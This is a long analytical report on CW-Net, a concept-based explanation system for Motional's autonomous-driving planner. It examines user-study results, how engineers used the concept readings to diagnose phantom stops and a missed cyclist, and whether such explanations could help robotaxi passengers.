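Suppose "significantly" has its statistical meaning, and the researchers split the 99 people in the larger study into two nearly equal groups and compared one score per person. The groups' average scores would then have differed by at least roughly 0.4 standard deviations (d = 0.4). With a difference of that size, a person who saw the concepts would predict better than a person who didn't in about 61% of random pairs. The real effect may have been much larger, and a design in which everyone tried both displays could have detected a smaller one.

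Nine experts are too few to show whether experts benefit as much as other people. With 9 in one group and 30 in the other, the benefits would have to differ by a d of nearly 0.8 to be significantly different. The experts also work for Motional, and some may already have known how the planner tends to behave. That could have made the display less useful to them, because they had less to learn, or more useful, because they knew how to read it.

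### Situational awareness

Situational awareness means knowing what is happening around you well enough to act on it. Researchers commonly divide it into three levels: noticing what is relevant, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. A safety driver might notice a cyclist, understand that the planner is ignoring the cyclist, and anticipate that the car will keep going unless something else stops it. The preprint's agreement ratings mostly concern understanding, while a prediction task tests whether people can also anticipate what the car will do.

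In the study of 99 people, the researchers compared the concepts with information about speed and steering, which was a much harder comparison than the preprint's generic sentence. A car that is slowing down will probably still be slowing a moment later, and a turn of the wheel often shows where the car is going. Anyone in the car can feel most of this without a screen, so a display of concepts is worth having only if it adds to what they can already tell.

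The display may have helped participants predict the car by showing them part of its plan, rather than by explaining its decisions. In the preprint's shorter list, five of the eight concepts describe the car's own steering or speed. The display shows them for the trajectory that the planner has chosen, which covers the next few seconds, so a high reading for "stopped" can reveal the planner's next move before the speed changes. This assumes that the published study used a similar list.

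Seeing the plan in advance would still help a safety driver, but that doesn't require a concept network, because the car's dashboard already draws the chosen trajectory on a map. The researchers could have shown another group only that drawing. If people given the concepts predicted better than this group, the concepts would have helped for some reason beyond revealing the plan.

### Whose behaviour were people predicting?

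The manual driving in the recordings for the study of 99 people makes its result harder to interpret.

Participants may have predicted what the car did in the recording. If so, they were predicting a human driver. The planner learned from human driving, so its concepts could be good clues to what a person would do next. If ASV rises as the car approaches a queue, for example, the human driver will probably brake. But the result would then show that the concepts help people understand traffic, not that they help people anticipate the planner's mistakes. Causal faithfulness would also offer no advantage, because the planner's decision didn't move the car.

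Alternatively, participants may have predicted what the planner would have done. The researchers could have checked those answers against the planner's trajectories for the same recordings. This would be a better test of CW-Net, but the video would still show what the human driver did. If the planner would have stopped but the driver kept going, the next few seconds of video would show a situation the car would not have reached under the planner's control.

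The Rundown doesn't say which of these the researchers used. On the track, a fault in the car's planning software could cause a phantom stop. That can't happen in a recording of a person driving, although a human driver can also brake unexpectedly.

### Why surprises are the harder test

On most stretches of road, people can predict a car well without any explanation. In an invented example, a car carries on normally in 95 of 100 moments and brakes unexpectedly in the other five. Someone who always predicts that it will carry on is right 95% of the time but misses all five times it brakes.

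Now suppose that a display helps the same person predict three of the five surprises, but also makes them expect a stop three times when the car carries on. They are right about 92 ordinary moments and three surprising ones, so their score is still 95%. Overall accuracy doesn't show the large difference the display made to predicting surprises, which are the moments that matter.

The measure d′, which Berge and colleagues used for a car's ability to tell hazards from noise, can separate these two cases. The person who catches three of the five surprises has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of about 3%, which gives

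d′ = Z(0.60) − Z(0.032) ≈ 2.1

Someone who always gives the same answer can't tell surprises from ordinary moments. Reporting hits and false alarms separately would also show whether people had learned to spot surprises or had only become more nervous. Nervous people would predict more of the real stops, but also many stops that never came.

The reported improvement during surprising events is the most promising of the published results, but its value depends on how the researchers chose the events. It would be good evidence that the display helps if they chose the events for the car's unusual behavior, before looking at the concepts. If they instead chose moments when a concept had clearly changed, the display would have had something useful to show every time, and the result would be weak evidence about surprises in general.

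The timing of the pause in the video also matters. On the track, ASV peaked during the stops at the cone. A reading that rises only as the car begins to brake can help people understand the stop afterwards, but it comes too late to help them predict it. Pausing each recording at several points, perhaps three, two and one seconds before the event, would show how much warning people get.

### From watching to driving

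Predicting the car is only part of a safety driver's job. The driver also has to watch the road, track the speed, be ready to take the wheel and decide whether an odd reading justifies an intervention. Someone watching a video at home can give the screen their full attention, and a wrong answer does no harm. In the study of 99 people, the researchers also excluded participants who failed attention checks. That is sensible in an online study, but it means the results describe attentive viewers, and safety drivers may be less attentive several hours into a shift.

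Drivers also have little time to use an explanation. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour towards a cyclist 40 metres ahead needs about 15 metres to stop if it brakes firmly, at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves 25 metres, or a little under two seconds, for the driver to notice the problem, decide to act and press the brake. If finding and reading BIKE takes one second, less than one second remains for everything else. A person who needs five seconds to reach the right answer in a video would brake too late to avoid the cyclist.

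Results from people who are actually driving are therefore a useful comparison. In the race-track lessons mentioned earlier, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) examined driving performance and cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. They suspected that learners who also heard the reasons were overloaded, so it is doubtful that the gains from watching videos would fully carry over to driving.

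A warning that comes at the wrong moment can also do harm. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, tested this with 36 people in a driving simulator. Participants drove through a roundabout with a system that warned of imminent crashes earlier or later than intended. Trust was higher in the group with smaller timing errors and grew over time, while it fell in the group with larger errors. When the errors were large, increasing them further also made people drive less safely.

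These people were driving the car themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a safety driver would take over from a planner. CW-Net's percentages also aren't crash warnings. But the change in trust over time is relevant, because three short videos can't show what happens after weeks of use. In the preprint's tests on stored data, only a fifth of the ASV flags were correct. A driver who repeatedly sees ASV rise with no stopped vehicle and no braking may stop looking at it, and so miss it when it precedes a phantom stop.

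Zhang and colleagues also trained a model that predicts trust with 86% accuracy from people's demographic details and the movement of their vehicles. A similar model could be useful in tests of CW-Net, since a safety driver can't fill in a questionnaire in the middle of a stop. But it would need different data, because the planner controls most of the car's movement. The moments when the driver takes over, or moves a foot towards the brake, would probably be more informative.

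Measuring takeovers can also lead to a different conclusion than using questionnaires. Drivers who saw the uncertainty bars that Helldin and colleagues tested took control sooner, but the bars might look like a failure if judged by trust alone.

A closer test of CW-Net would use a silent failure, in which the automation goes wrong without alerting the driver. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies such failures in semi-automated cars. Researchers could base a simulator test on the cyclist incident, letting the planner drive towards a virtual cyclist with the backup system switched off. They would give the concept display to half of the safety drivers and record how far from the cyclist each driver took over. The test would also need runs in which the planner responds to cyclists correctly, to reveal unnecessary takeovers.

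## How did Motional's engineers use it, and what was fixed?

Finding and fixing the fault behind a bad stop takes more than correctly predicting what the car will do. On the track, CW-Net gave the team clues about four incidents, and later analysis confirmed the cause of two. Tomov writes that the researchers resolved a third, the stop at the traffic cone, but neither the preprint nor MIT's and Motional's accounts of the published paper describe a fix.

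### From a reading to a cause

The track investigations suggest a working method:

1. Notice something odd, and write down the obvious explanation.
2. Look for a concept that is high or low when it shouldn't be.
3. Use that reading to form a rival explanation, one that predicts something different from the first.
4. Change one thing on the track and repeat the run.
5. Inspect the logs and the planner's inputs to find out which part of the software is responsible.

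No single incident clearly shows the whole method working. The crew changed only one thing when they removed the cone, but moving the car took it away from both the parked cars and the pickup zone. The published accounts of the cyclist incident describe no step between the reading and the later analysis.

The concepts help most with the third step. The Rundown suggests that they can turn an engineer's first guess into a testable hypothesis, and so help the engineer choose the next test. The readings can be useful for this even if they are often wrong. In an invented example, a stop has ten equally likely causes, and checking each one takes one test. An engineer who checks them in random order needs 5.5 tests on average to find the cause. If the concepts point to the right cause half the time, and the engineer always checks that one first, the average falls to 3.5. The readings save time on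 average as long as they are right more than one time in ten, which is the success rate of a random guess.

A safety driver can't be so tolerant, because the driver may have to act on a reading before anybody has tested it.

Some tests are easier to run on a recording than on the track. To investigate Urban Driver's failures, Heim and colleagues took a moment from the drive and ran the software on it twice, once with the settings the car had used and once with an alternative. Engineers could test the effect of the parked cars in a similar way. They could delete those cars from the perception summary, leave the test car and the pickup zone where they were, and see whether the planner now chose to drive on. That would distinguish between two explanations that the crew's own test could not separate.

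### What the team confirmed

The last column of this table gives repairs that would suit each fault. Motional hasn't reported carrying out any of them.

| Symptom | Reading | Confirmed cause | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car wouldn't drive on near a pickup zone | High CLOSE | None, though the car could continue once it was away from the parked cars | Train the planner on more departures beside parked cars, or adjust Lab2Car if its limits held the car back |
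| The car kept stopping at a traffic cone | ASV peaked | None, though removing the cone ruled it out | Find out what raises ASV there, then retrain the planner or repair the trajectory generator |
| The car stopped for a cyclist, apparently correctly | BIKE below 1% | The planner had no suitable cyclist inputs, and a backup system braked | Give the planner those inputs and retrain it |
| The car braked for no visible reason (the incident left out of the preprint's main account) | High ASV | The trajectory generator failed | Repair the generator |

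The team found both confirmed causes through analysis after the drive. BIKE had pointed them to the right part of the planner, while ASV had pointed to the wrong one. An engineer who acted on ASV alone might have spent weeks collecting scenes of empty lanes and retraining the network, and the car would have kept braking because the generator was still broken.

### Why was BIKE silent?

A low BIKE reading beside a real cyclist could come from missing inputs, too few training scenes or a poor classifier, and the screen would look much the same in each case.

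The inputs are the easiest to check. An engineer can give the planner the same scene with and without the cyclist and compare the resulting zᵢ, the planner's description of the scene and one candidate. If the two are identical, the planner can't respond to the cyclist, and extra training scenes won't help until somebody connects the missing input. If they differ, the engineer can count the separate cyclist encounters in the training set, then try a better classifier on the same zᵢ values.

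The size of the reading may also be a clue. A classifier that can't detect cyclists does best by giving every scene the same probability, which depends on how common the BIKE label was in training. If the label applied to 1% of the examples, the ordinary loss would produce an output of 1%. The basic focal loss, with γ at 2, would produce about 15%, because it pulls probabilities towards the middle. With that loss, the output would be below 1% only if the label applied to no more than about three examples in a million, or about eight of the 3 million scenes in the preprint's largest training set.

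So missing inputs may be only part of the explanation, and the training set may also have had hardly any labelled cyclists. This is far from certain, because the team may have used a different γ and the copying loss also affects the output. The classifier could also have learned to rely on the surroundings, giving a lower BIKE output on an empty track than on a street where people cycle.

BIKE seems to have raised so many false alarms on held-out data but stayed below 1% on the track, and neither the preprint nor any later account explains this contradiction. The classifier's use of the surroundings might also be the cause. If it had learned to recognise streets where people cycle, it could raise false alarms all over the city but none on the track. The team could check by plotting BIKE against location in the held-out recordings, and by stating the threshold that counted as a "yes".

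### The bias towards CLOSE and STOPPED

Kenny and colleagues also noticed a general bias towards CLOSE and STOPPED, the concept for standing still. They linked it to the car's slow driving during the tests but didn't verify this.

The guess is reasonable because a car in city traffic usually moves slowly when it is in a queue or approaching a red light, with other vehicles nearby and a stop coming up. A network trained on such recordings could easily learn to treat low speed as a sign of nearby vehicles and an upcoming stop. On a private track, where the car moves slowly for other reasons, that association would produce high readings with nothing around.

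The bias makes the CLOSE reading beside the parked cars less informative. Imagine an engineer who thinks it equally likely that the planner is responding to the parked cars or only to its own low speed. Suppose CLOSE would be high 90% of the time if the planner were responding to the cars. If low speed alone rarely produced a high CLOSE, say 10% of the time, then seeing one should make the engineer 90% sure that the cars are responsible:

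0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90

If low speed alone produced a high CLOSE 60% of the time, the same reading should make the engineer only 60% sure:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60

These percentages are invented too, but the team could measure the real ones in a few extra runs by driving an empty stretch at several speeds and recording the usual value of CLOSE at each. If the value fell as the car sped up, slow driving would be the likely cause of the high readings. Engineers could then judge a reading by how far it rose above the normal value for that speed. STOPPED needs more care, because a high value is correct when the car is standing still, and the car stopped often in these tests.

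### Did Motional repair the phantom stop?

Tomov writes that the explanation helped the researchers "understand, predict, and ultimately resolve the car's quirk", but he doesn't say what, if anything, they changed. "Resolve" could mean that they retrained the planner and the car no longer stopped there, or only that they worked out why it was stopping. The preprint describes no retrained planner and no before-and-after test of a repair. MIT News writes only that the information from the cyclist test "could also help engineers fix the model", and quotes Kenny as saying that an engineer could use the data "to potentially improve the system".

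Engineers would probably have to start by repairing the original black-box planner. They could then train CW-Net to copy the repaired version. Suppose the original planner also stops at the cone's location, and engineers try to fix the problem in CW-Net alone by adding thousands of correctly labelled empty lanes to its training set. The concept loss would lower ASV there. But the copying loss would still penalise CW-Net for driving on where the original planner stops, so the new reward layer, R′, might learn to brake for some other combination of percentages. The car would stop as before, and the display would no longer give the engineer a clue to the cause.

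Fixing the cyclist fault would take even more work. Once the planner receives information about cyclists, it has to learn how people drive around them. That changes the contents of zᵢ, so the engineers would also have to retrain the classifier, C, and R′.

Motional's own track tests of Lab2Car's stay-behind rule are a good example of a before-and-after comparison. Heim and colleagues staged eight scenarios in which the car followed another vehicle and nine in which a vehicle cut in. There were two takeovers in 264 metres of driving without the rule and none in 1,327 metres with it. If the rule had made no difference and a takeover had been equally likely on every metre, the chance of both happening in the 264 metres without it would have been about 3%. Heim and colleagues also reported what the rule didn't fix, and kept Urban Driver off public roads partly because it still got stuck after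 stopping.

The obvious way to test the fix for the phantom stop is to drive the same stretch again. If the car used to stop there every time, even one clean pass is encouraging, but the team would need about 59 in a row to be 95% confident that it now stops on fewer than 5% of approaches. They would also have to try other empty stretches, in case the repair worked only at that spot. Finally, they would have to test the car with real stopped vehicles, because a planner that had learned to ignore them would still pass the empty-road test.

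### Is CW-Net in Motional's current cars?

Motional may have replaced the faulty planner instead of repairing it, since Tomov says the tests used an earlier experimental version. Tomov, Sang Uk Lee and Yunqing Hu worked on both CW-Net and the planner in *TreeIRL*, which combines inverse reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Its evaluation included more than 500 miles of autonomous driving around Las Vegas. The *TreeIRL* abstract doesn't connect the new planner with the faults that CW-Net exposed.

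Motional's robotaxi has also changed. It runs a new end-to-end system that uses what Motional calls Large Driving Models, according to Hyundai Motor Group's *Motional's Las Vegas Robotaxi Pilot*. Motional writes that the redesign gives its engineers "enough introspection" to see where in the software a problem begins, but doesn't credit CW-Net with this. Motional's list of technical posts includes Tomov's article but no follow-up about a repair or about CW-Net in the fleet.

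There is no public evidence that Motional's current cars use CW-Net, or that its readings led to a change in their software. Companies don't usually publish every internal fix, so engineers may have used CW-Net more than public accounts show.

Some of Motional's cars also no longer have safety drivers, who are CW-Net's most obvious users. The company now carries Uber customers in Las Vegas in fully driverless vehicles (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). In those vehicles, CW-Net would be useful mainly to passengers and to engineers studying recordings.

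Putting CW-Net into those cars would also require a safety review. Motional maintains a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk in its intended use. Changes to the software trigger a review of that case, and the company's Safety Review Board decides whether a release can go ahead. The full CW-Net replaces the part of the planner that ranks trajectories, so the review would have to cover the car's driving as well as its explanations. Engineers can avoid most of that work by running CW-Net on recorded drives, because its mistakes there can't affect how a car moves.

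### What another team would need

The Rundown reports that the project's website calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. Another team could test it elsewhere, but would need access to a planner's internals. A company that buys its planner as a sealed product would need the supplier's help to get that access.

Labelled concepts are the next requirement. MIT's 130 million examples probably come from about 900,000 scenes. At ten seconds a scene, labelling them by hand would take around 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Software could label some concepts automatically. For instance, it could use recorded positions to label CLOSE, which depends on whether another vehicle is within 3 metres. But if the car's perception system missed the vehicle, the label would be wrong.

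The team would also need the planner's original training data, or at least a searchable index of it. Without either, an engineer who sees the BIKE concept fail to activate can't find out how many cyclists were in that data.

Good logs would help too, and they needn't be large. Saving ten concepts for all 146 candidates takes about 6 kilobytes per decision at four bytes per number, or about 210 megabytes an hour if the planner made ten decisions a second. With these values, an engineer could check whether a concept differed between candidates. The log should also include both the trajectory the planner chose and the one the car followed, so that engineers can spot a bad plan even if a backup system overrode it.

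Neither MIT's nor Motional's announcement offers the planner, its trained weights or the labelled scenes for download. Outside researchers could build something similar from public parts. Kenny's earlier wrapper, PW-Net, has public code, and nuPlan's creators have already sorted its recordings by scenario type. A substitute for the planner is harder to find. Heim and colleagues trained an open-source version of Urban Driver on nuPlan data, but it produces a trajectory directly and has no scoring layer for CW-Net to replace. Researchers would need to find an open planner that scores candidate trajectories or add a scoring layer themselves. They could then test the method but not reproduce the incidents on the track, because those faults belong to Motional's planner.

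## What could passengers gain from it?

MIT and Motional both name passengers among the people CW-Net could help. MIT News writes that CW-Net's explanations can correct passengers' misconceptions about how a vehicle behaves. But neither that article nor Tomov's describes a trial with passengers in a moving car. The researchers tested CW-Net with a safety driver on a track and with people answering questions online. Any argument that passengers would benefit therefore depends on what a rider could do with the information, and on studies of other kinds of explanation.

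### What a rider can do with a warning

MIT News suggests that a passenger may need to react rapidly to prevent a collision. Riders in a driverless taxi can rarely do this, because they aren't there to steer or brake. Jane Manchun Wong found a list of the controls Waymo riders do have in the company's app, in the instructions for an assistant it had not yet released. She published it in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. Riders can tap a button to make the car pull over and confirm the request on a second screen, or they can call support. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's regulator, adds that riders can move their drop-off point and sound the horn. None of these controls would help a rider prevent a collision with a cyclist two seconds ahead.

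A passenger who doubts the car can end the trip early or choose a human driver next time, and one who expects a hard stop can brace for it. Passengers have more time to read an explanation than a safety driver does, and they can look at a screen without neglecting the road. But they have no training, no crew to discuss the explanation with, and no chance to repeat the stop with the traffic cone removed.

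### What earlier experiments found

The best-documented experiment on what a car should tell people tested drivers rather than passengers. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) put 64 students in a simulator that braked automatically when a collision was imminent. About a second before the car braked, one group heard what it would do ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard nothing.

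Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who heard both what it was doing and why. Giving a reason also made people rate the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable, by about half a standard deviation. But the group that heard both messages had the most negative feelings, which Koo and colleagues put down to overload. They report p < 0.001 for this effect on feelings, but their test statistic, F(1, 60) = 5.90, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, so the evidence is weaker than reported.

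Passengers don't drive, so the driving results don't apply to them. The results on attitudes favour giving only a short reason for what the car is doing. CW-Net's lists mix reasons with descriptions. ASV and CLOSE could be reasons, while SLOW and STOPPED describe the car's actions, and a passenger can already feel the car slowing down.

Earlier experiments reviewed in *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) found an inconsistent link between explanations and trust. Timing seems to matter as much as content. DBusiness quotes Lionel Robert, a researcher at the University of Michigan, as saying that explanations build trust only if people get them before the car acts, and that later ones "don't seem to do much". By that standard, an explanation of the phantom braking would have come too late to build trust, because ASV peaked only during the stops at the traffic cone. It might still have helped a rider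 decide whether to call support.

Riders don't seem to want explanations all the time. In a real-road study by Kim and colleagues, *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), a person secretly played the part of the automated system. Participants preferred explanations in critical and risky traffic to constant information about the car's behaviour. For *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), Shen, Yang and colleagues had people rate how necessary an explanation was in 1,103 driving videos, and they too wanted one mostly in emergencies and near-crashes. CW-Net's dashboard instead updates every percentage throughout the drive. Both studies measured preferences, though, which may differ from what would give people an accurate idea of the danger.

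### When the explanation is wrong

The experiment closest to CW-Net's problem used passengers and deliberately included mistakes. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) gave 39 people virtual-reality rides in a simulated automated car. A voice explained the car's actions, for example that it was stopping because a cyclist had stopped in its lane. Each person heard vague explanations that hid the perception system's errors, specific ones that revealed a few errors, and specific ones that revealed many. Some errors were as harmless as calling a van a bus.

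Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when specific explanations revealed many errors than when they revealed few. The comparison with vague explanations is harder to interpret, because Omeiza and colleagues write in their abstract that hiding the errors lowered feelings of safety, but in their introduction they report no significant effect of how specific the explanations were. The experiment therefore doesn't show that vague explanations are better, but it does suggest that detailed ones have to be right most of the time before passengers find them comforting.

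In the November 2024 preprint, only a fifth of CW-Net's ASV flags were correct. Showing a reason only when the car has stopped would improve on that, because a stopped vehicle ahead is a common reason for stopping. Suppose there is one in 60% of stops (an invented figure). The classifier flagged 89% of real cases and about 50% of the others, so if those rates also held during stops, the share of correct flags would be

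0.6 × 0.89 / (0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 0.50) ≈ 0.73

More than a quarter of the explanations would still be wrong, and every error would occur when there was no stopped vehicle ahead. Those cases include the stops that puzzle riders most. A passenger stopped on an empty road would read that the car was approaching a stopped vehicle, and might reasonably conclude that it had detected one that wasn't there.

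That conclusion would sometimes be correct, but the rider would learn only that the car had made an error, not whether the error was dangerous or whether anybody was dealing with it.

Some passengers can't make this comparison with the road. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision people about fully automated vehicles. They said they were used to trusting taxi drivers, support workers and strangers when getting around, but that trust had limits, and timely explanations and consistent behaviour helped to sustain it. A spoken reason could be more useful to them than to a rider who can see the van ahead, but they would also be less likely to notice when it was false.

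### What robotaxi riders see now

On 2 December 2026, Motional began carrying Uber customers in Las Vegas with nobody at the wheel. Supervised rides had been available since March, and Major (2026), in *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*, said that phase would help the company gather feedback from riders. Motional has no consumer app of its own, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). People book through Uber, which lets them decline a driverless car.

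The screen inside the car shows a map of the route and what the sensors have detected, including traffic signals, cones, vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles. According to The Las Vegas Focal's *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026), riders can get text and audio cues in English, Spanish, French and Korean, and can reach a person through the screen or the Uber app. The newspaper doesn't report whether any cues give reasons for the car's decisions.

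Waymo has given riders reasons for its cars' behaviour for years. Waymo (2019) described a "status layer" on top of its map of the surroundings. If the car stopped for longer than usual, the screen could show "yielding to pedestrians" and the pedestrians' locations. According to Google's design site, the screen dimmed buildings and drew pedestrians, cyclists and cones realistically to reassure riders that the car had detected them.

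Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduces a Calm Mode, which dims the screen and shows very little trip information. The same cars have a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini. It can send the car a request to pull over, but it has no access to real-time driving data, so it couldn't give the actual reason for a particular stop.

The instructions Wong found went further and barred the assistant from explaining or commenting on what the car was doing at that moment. It was to answer nervous riders with general assurances about safety. Those instructions were for an unreleased version, which also couldn't request a pullover, so Waymo may have changed them. Such a rule is understandable, since an assistant that guesses at why the car did something could easily be wrong. But if riders get the same reassurance however the car is driving, it can't help them tell whether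 the car is driving safely.

### Reassurance and warranted doubt

CW-Net's most plausible benefit to passengers is during a long stop. If a robotaxi waits behind a delivery van, the rider could learn from the message "approaching stopped vehicle" that the planner has detected the van and is responding to something like it. The rider might then stay in the car instead of getting out into traffic or calling support. Waymo's status message could have much the same effect, but CW-Net's would come from numbers the planner used to choose the trajectory. This would be an advantage only if the display showed the concept that mattered to that choice.

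Even then, the concept would explain why the car has stopped but not when it will move, and the planner's trajectory covers only the next few seconds. The message would be the same for a van with its driver inside and a van parked for the afternoon.

The cyclist incident is the best argument for giving passengers reasons to doubt the car. A passenger who saw the cyclist on the map would probably have felt reassured, as the safety driver did, and the low BIKE reading would have been a reason for less confidence. There is no evidence that Motional's current cars have this fault. But a screen full of detected objects encourages people to assume that the car is taking each of them into account, which detection alone doesn't guarantee.

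It is less clear that the rider is the right person to warn. A passenger who correctly suspected the planner could end the trip, but the car could still pick up someone else unless the company took it out of service. It would make more sense to report a mismatch between the detected cyclist and a low BIKE reading to Motional's engineers, and to resolve it before the car carried anyone. Relying on passengers to interpret the percentage would give them a safety job they never agreed to do.

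Researchers call the match between how much people trust a machine and how far it deserves that trust calibration. Riders have little chance of achieving it from their own experience. After 100 trips without a serious failure, a rider could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 3% per trip:

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A rate of 3% would be intolerable in a taxi. The fleet's safety record is a much better basis for deciding whether to get in, and a display of concepts adds almost nothing to it. But the display could help passengers judge whether a particular stop is normal.

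More trust therefore isn't necessarily a good result. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones. A rider who relaxes after reading "close to another vehicle" may do so simply because the car gave a reason. That reason could also be wrong, as it was in CW-Net's fourth track incident.

### A version for passengers

A passenger version would have to show far less than the dashboard in the test car. Percentages should go first, since riders have no way to learn what a 60% ASV usually leads to. The speed and steering concepts could go too. The car would then give only a short reason, and only when it stopped unexpectedly or for a long time.

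The software would need to check that reason before showing it. It could test whether the planner's choice depended on the concept, and compare the concept with what the perception system had detected. If ASV had affected the choice and there was a stopped vehicle in the lane, the screen could read "Stopping for the vehicle ahead". If there was no such vehicle, it could show that the car had stopped, that the reason was unclear and, if true, that support had been notified. The rider would learn that something was odd but not what the planner got wrong, which engineers could still see in the full reading.

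When the backup system stops the car, the explanation has to come from a part of the car other than CW-Net. The passenger display would have to be told which part of the software stopped the car, and it would need a sensible message for each.

CW-Net's short vocabulary would be an advantage here. Ten concepts in Motional's four languages make 40 phrases, so people could check every one in advance, record it as speech and test it with blind riders. Free-form explanations could cover more situations, but people couldn't check them all in advance.

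Motional's service would now be a good place for a trial. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, criticise earlier research for relying on surveys, simulators and technology enthusiasts. They found breathing, camera and voice measurements reliable and practical in their own field studies, in which 144 participants rode in automated vehicles in real traffic. Researchers could use such measurements to see whether a message calms a rider during a stop. They could also ask the rider a few questions straight afterwards, much as *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when an in-car agent should speak, used questionnaires about individual events.

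The trial would need many rides, because unexplained stops are uncommon. If one ride in 50 included such a stop (another invented figure), 2,000 rides with the current screen and 2,000 with the new messages would yield about 40 stops in each group. Besides how calm riders seemed, the researchers should record whether they called support when the car really was stuck and stayed seated when it was about to move, because a message that calmed riders equally in both situations would have failed.
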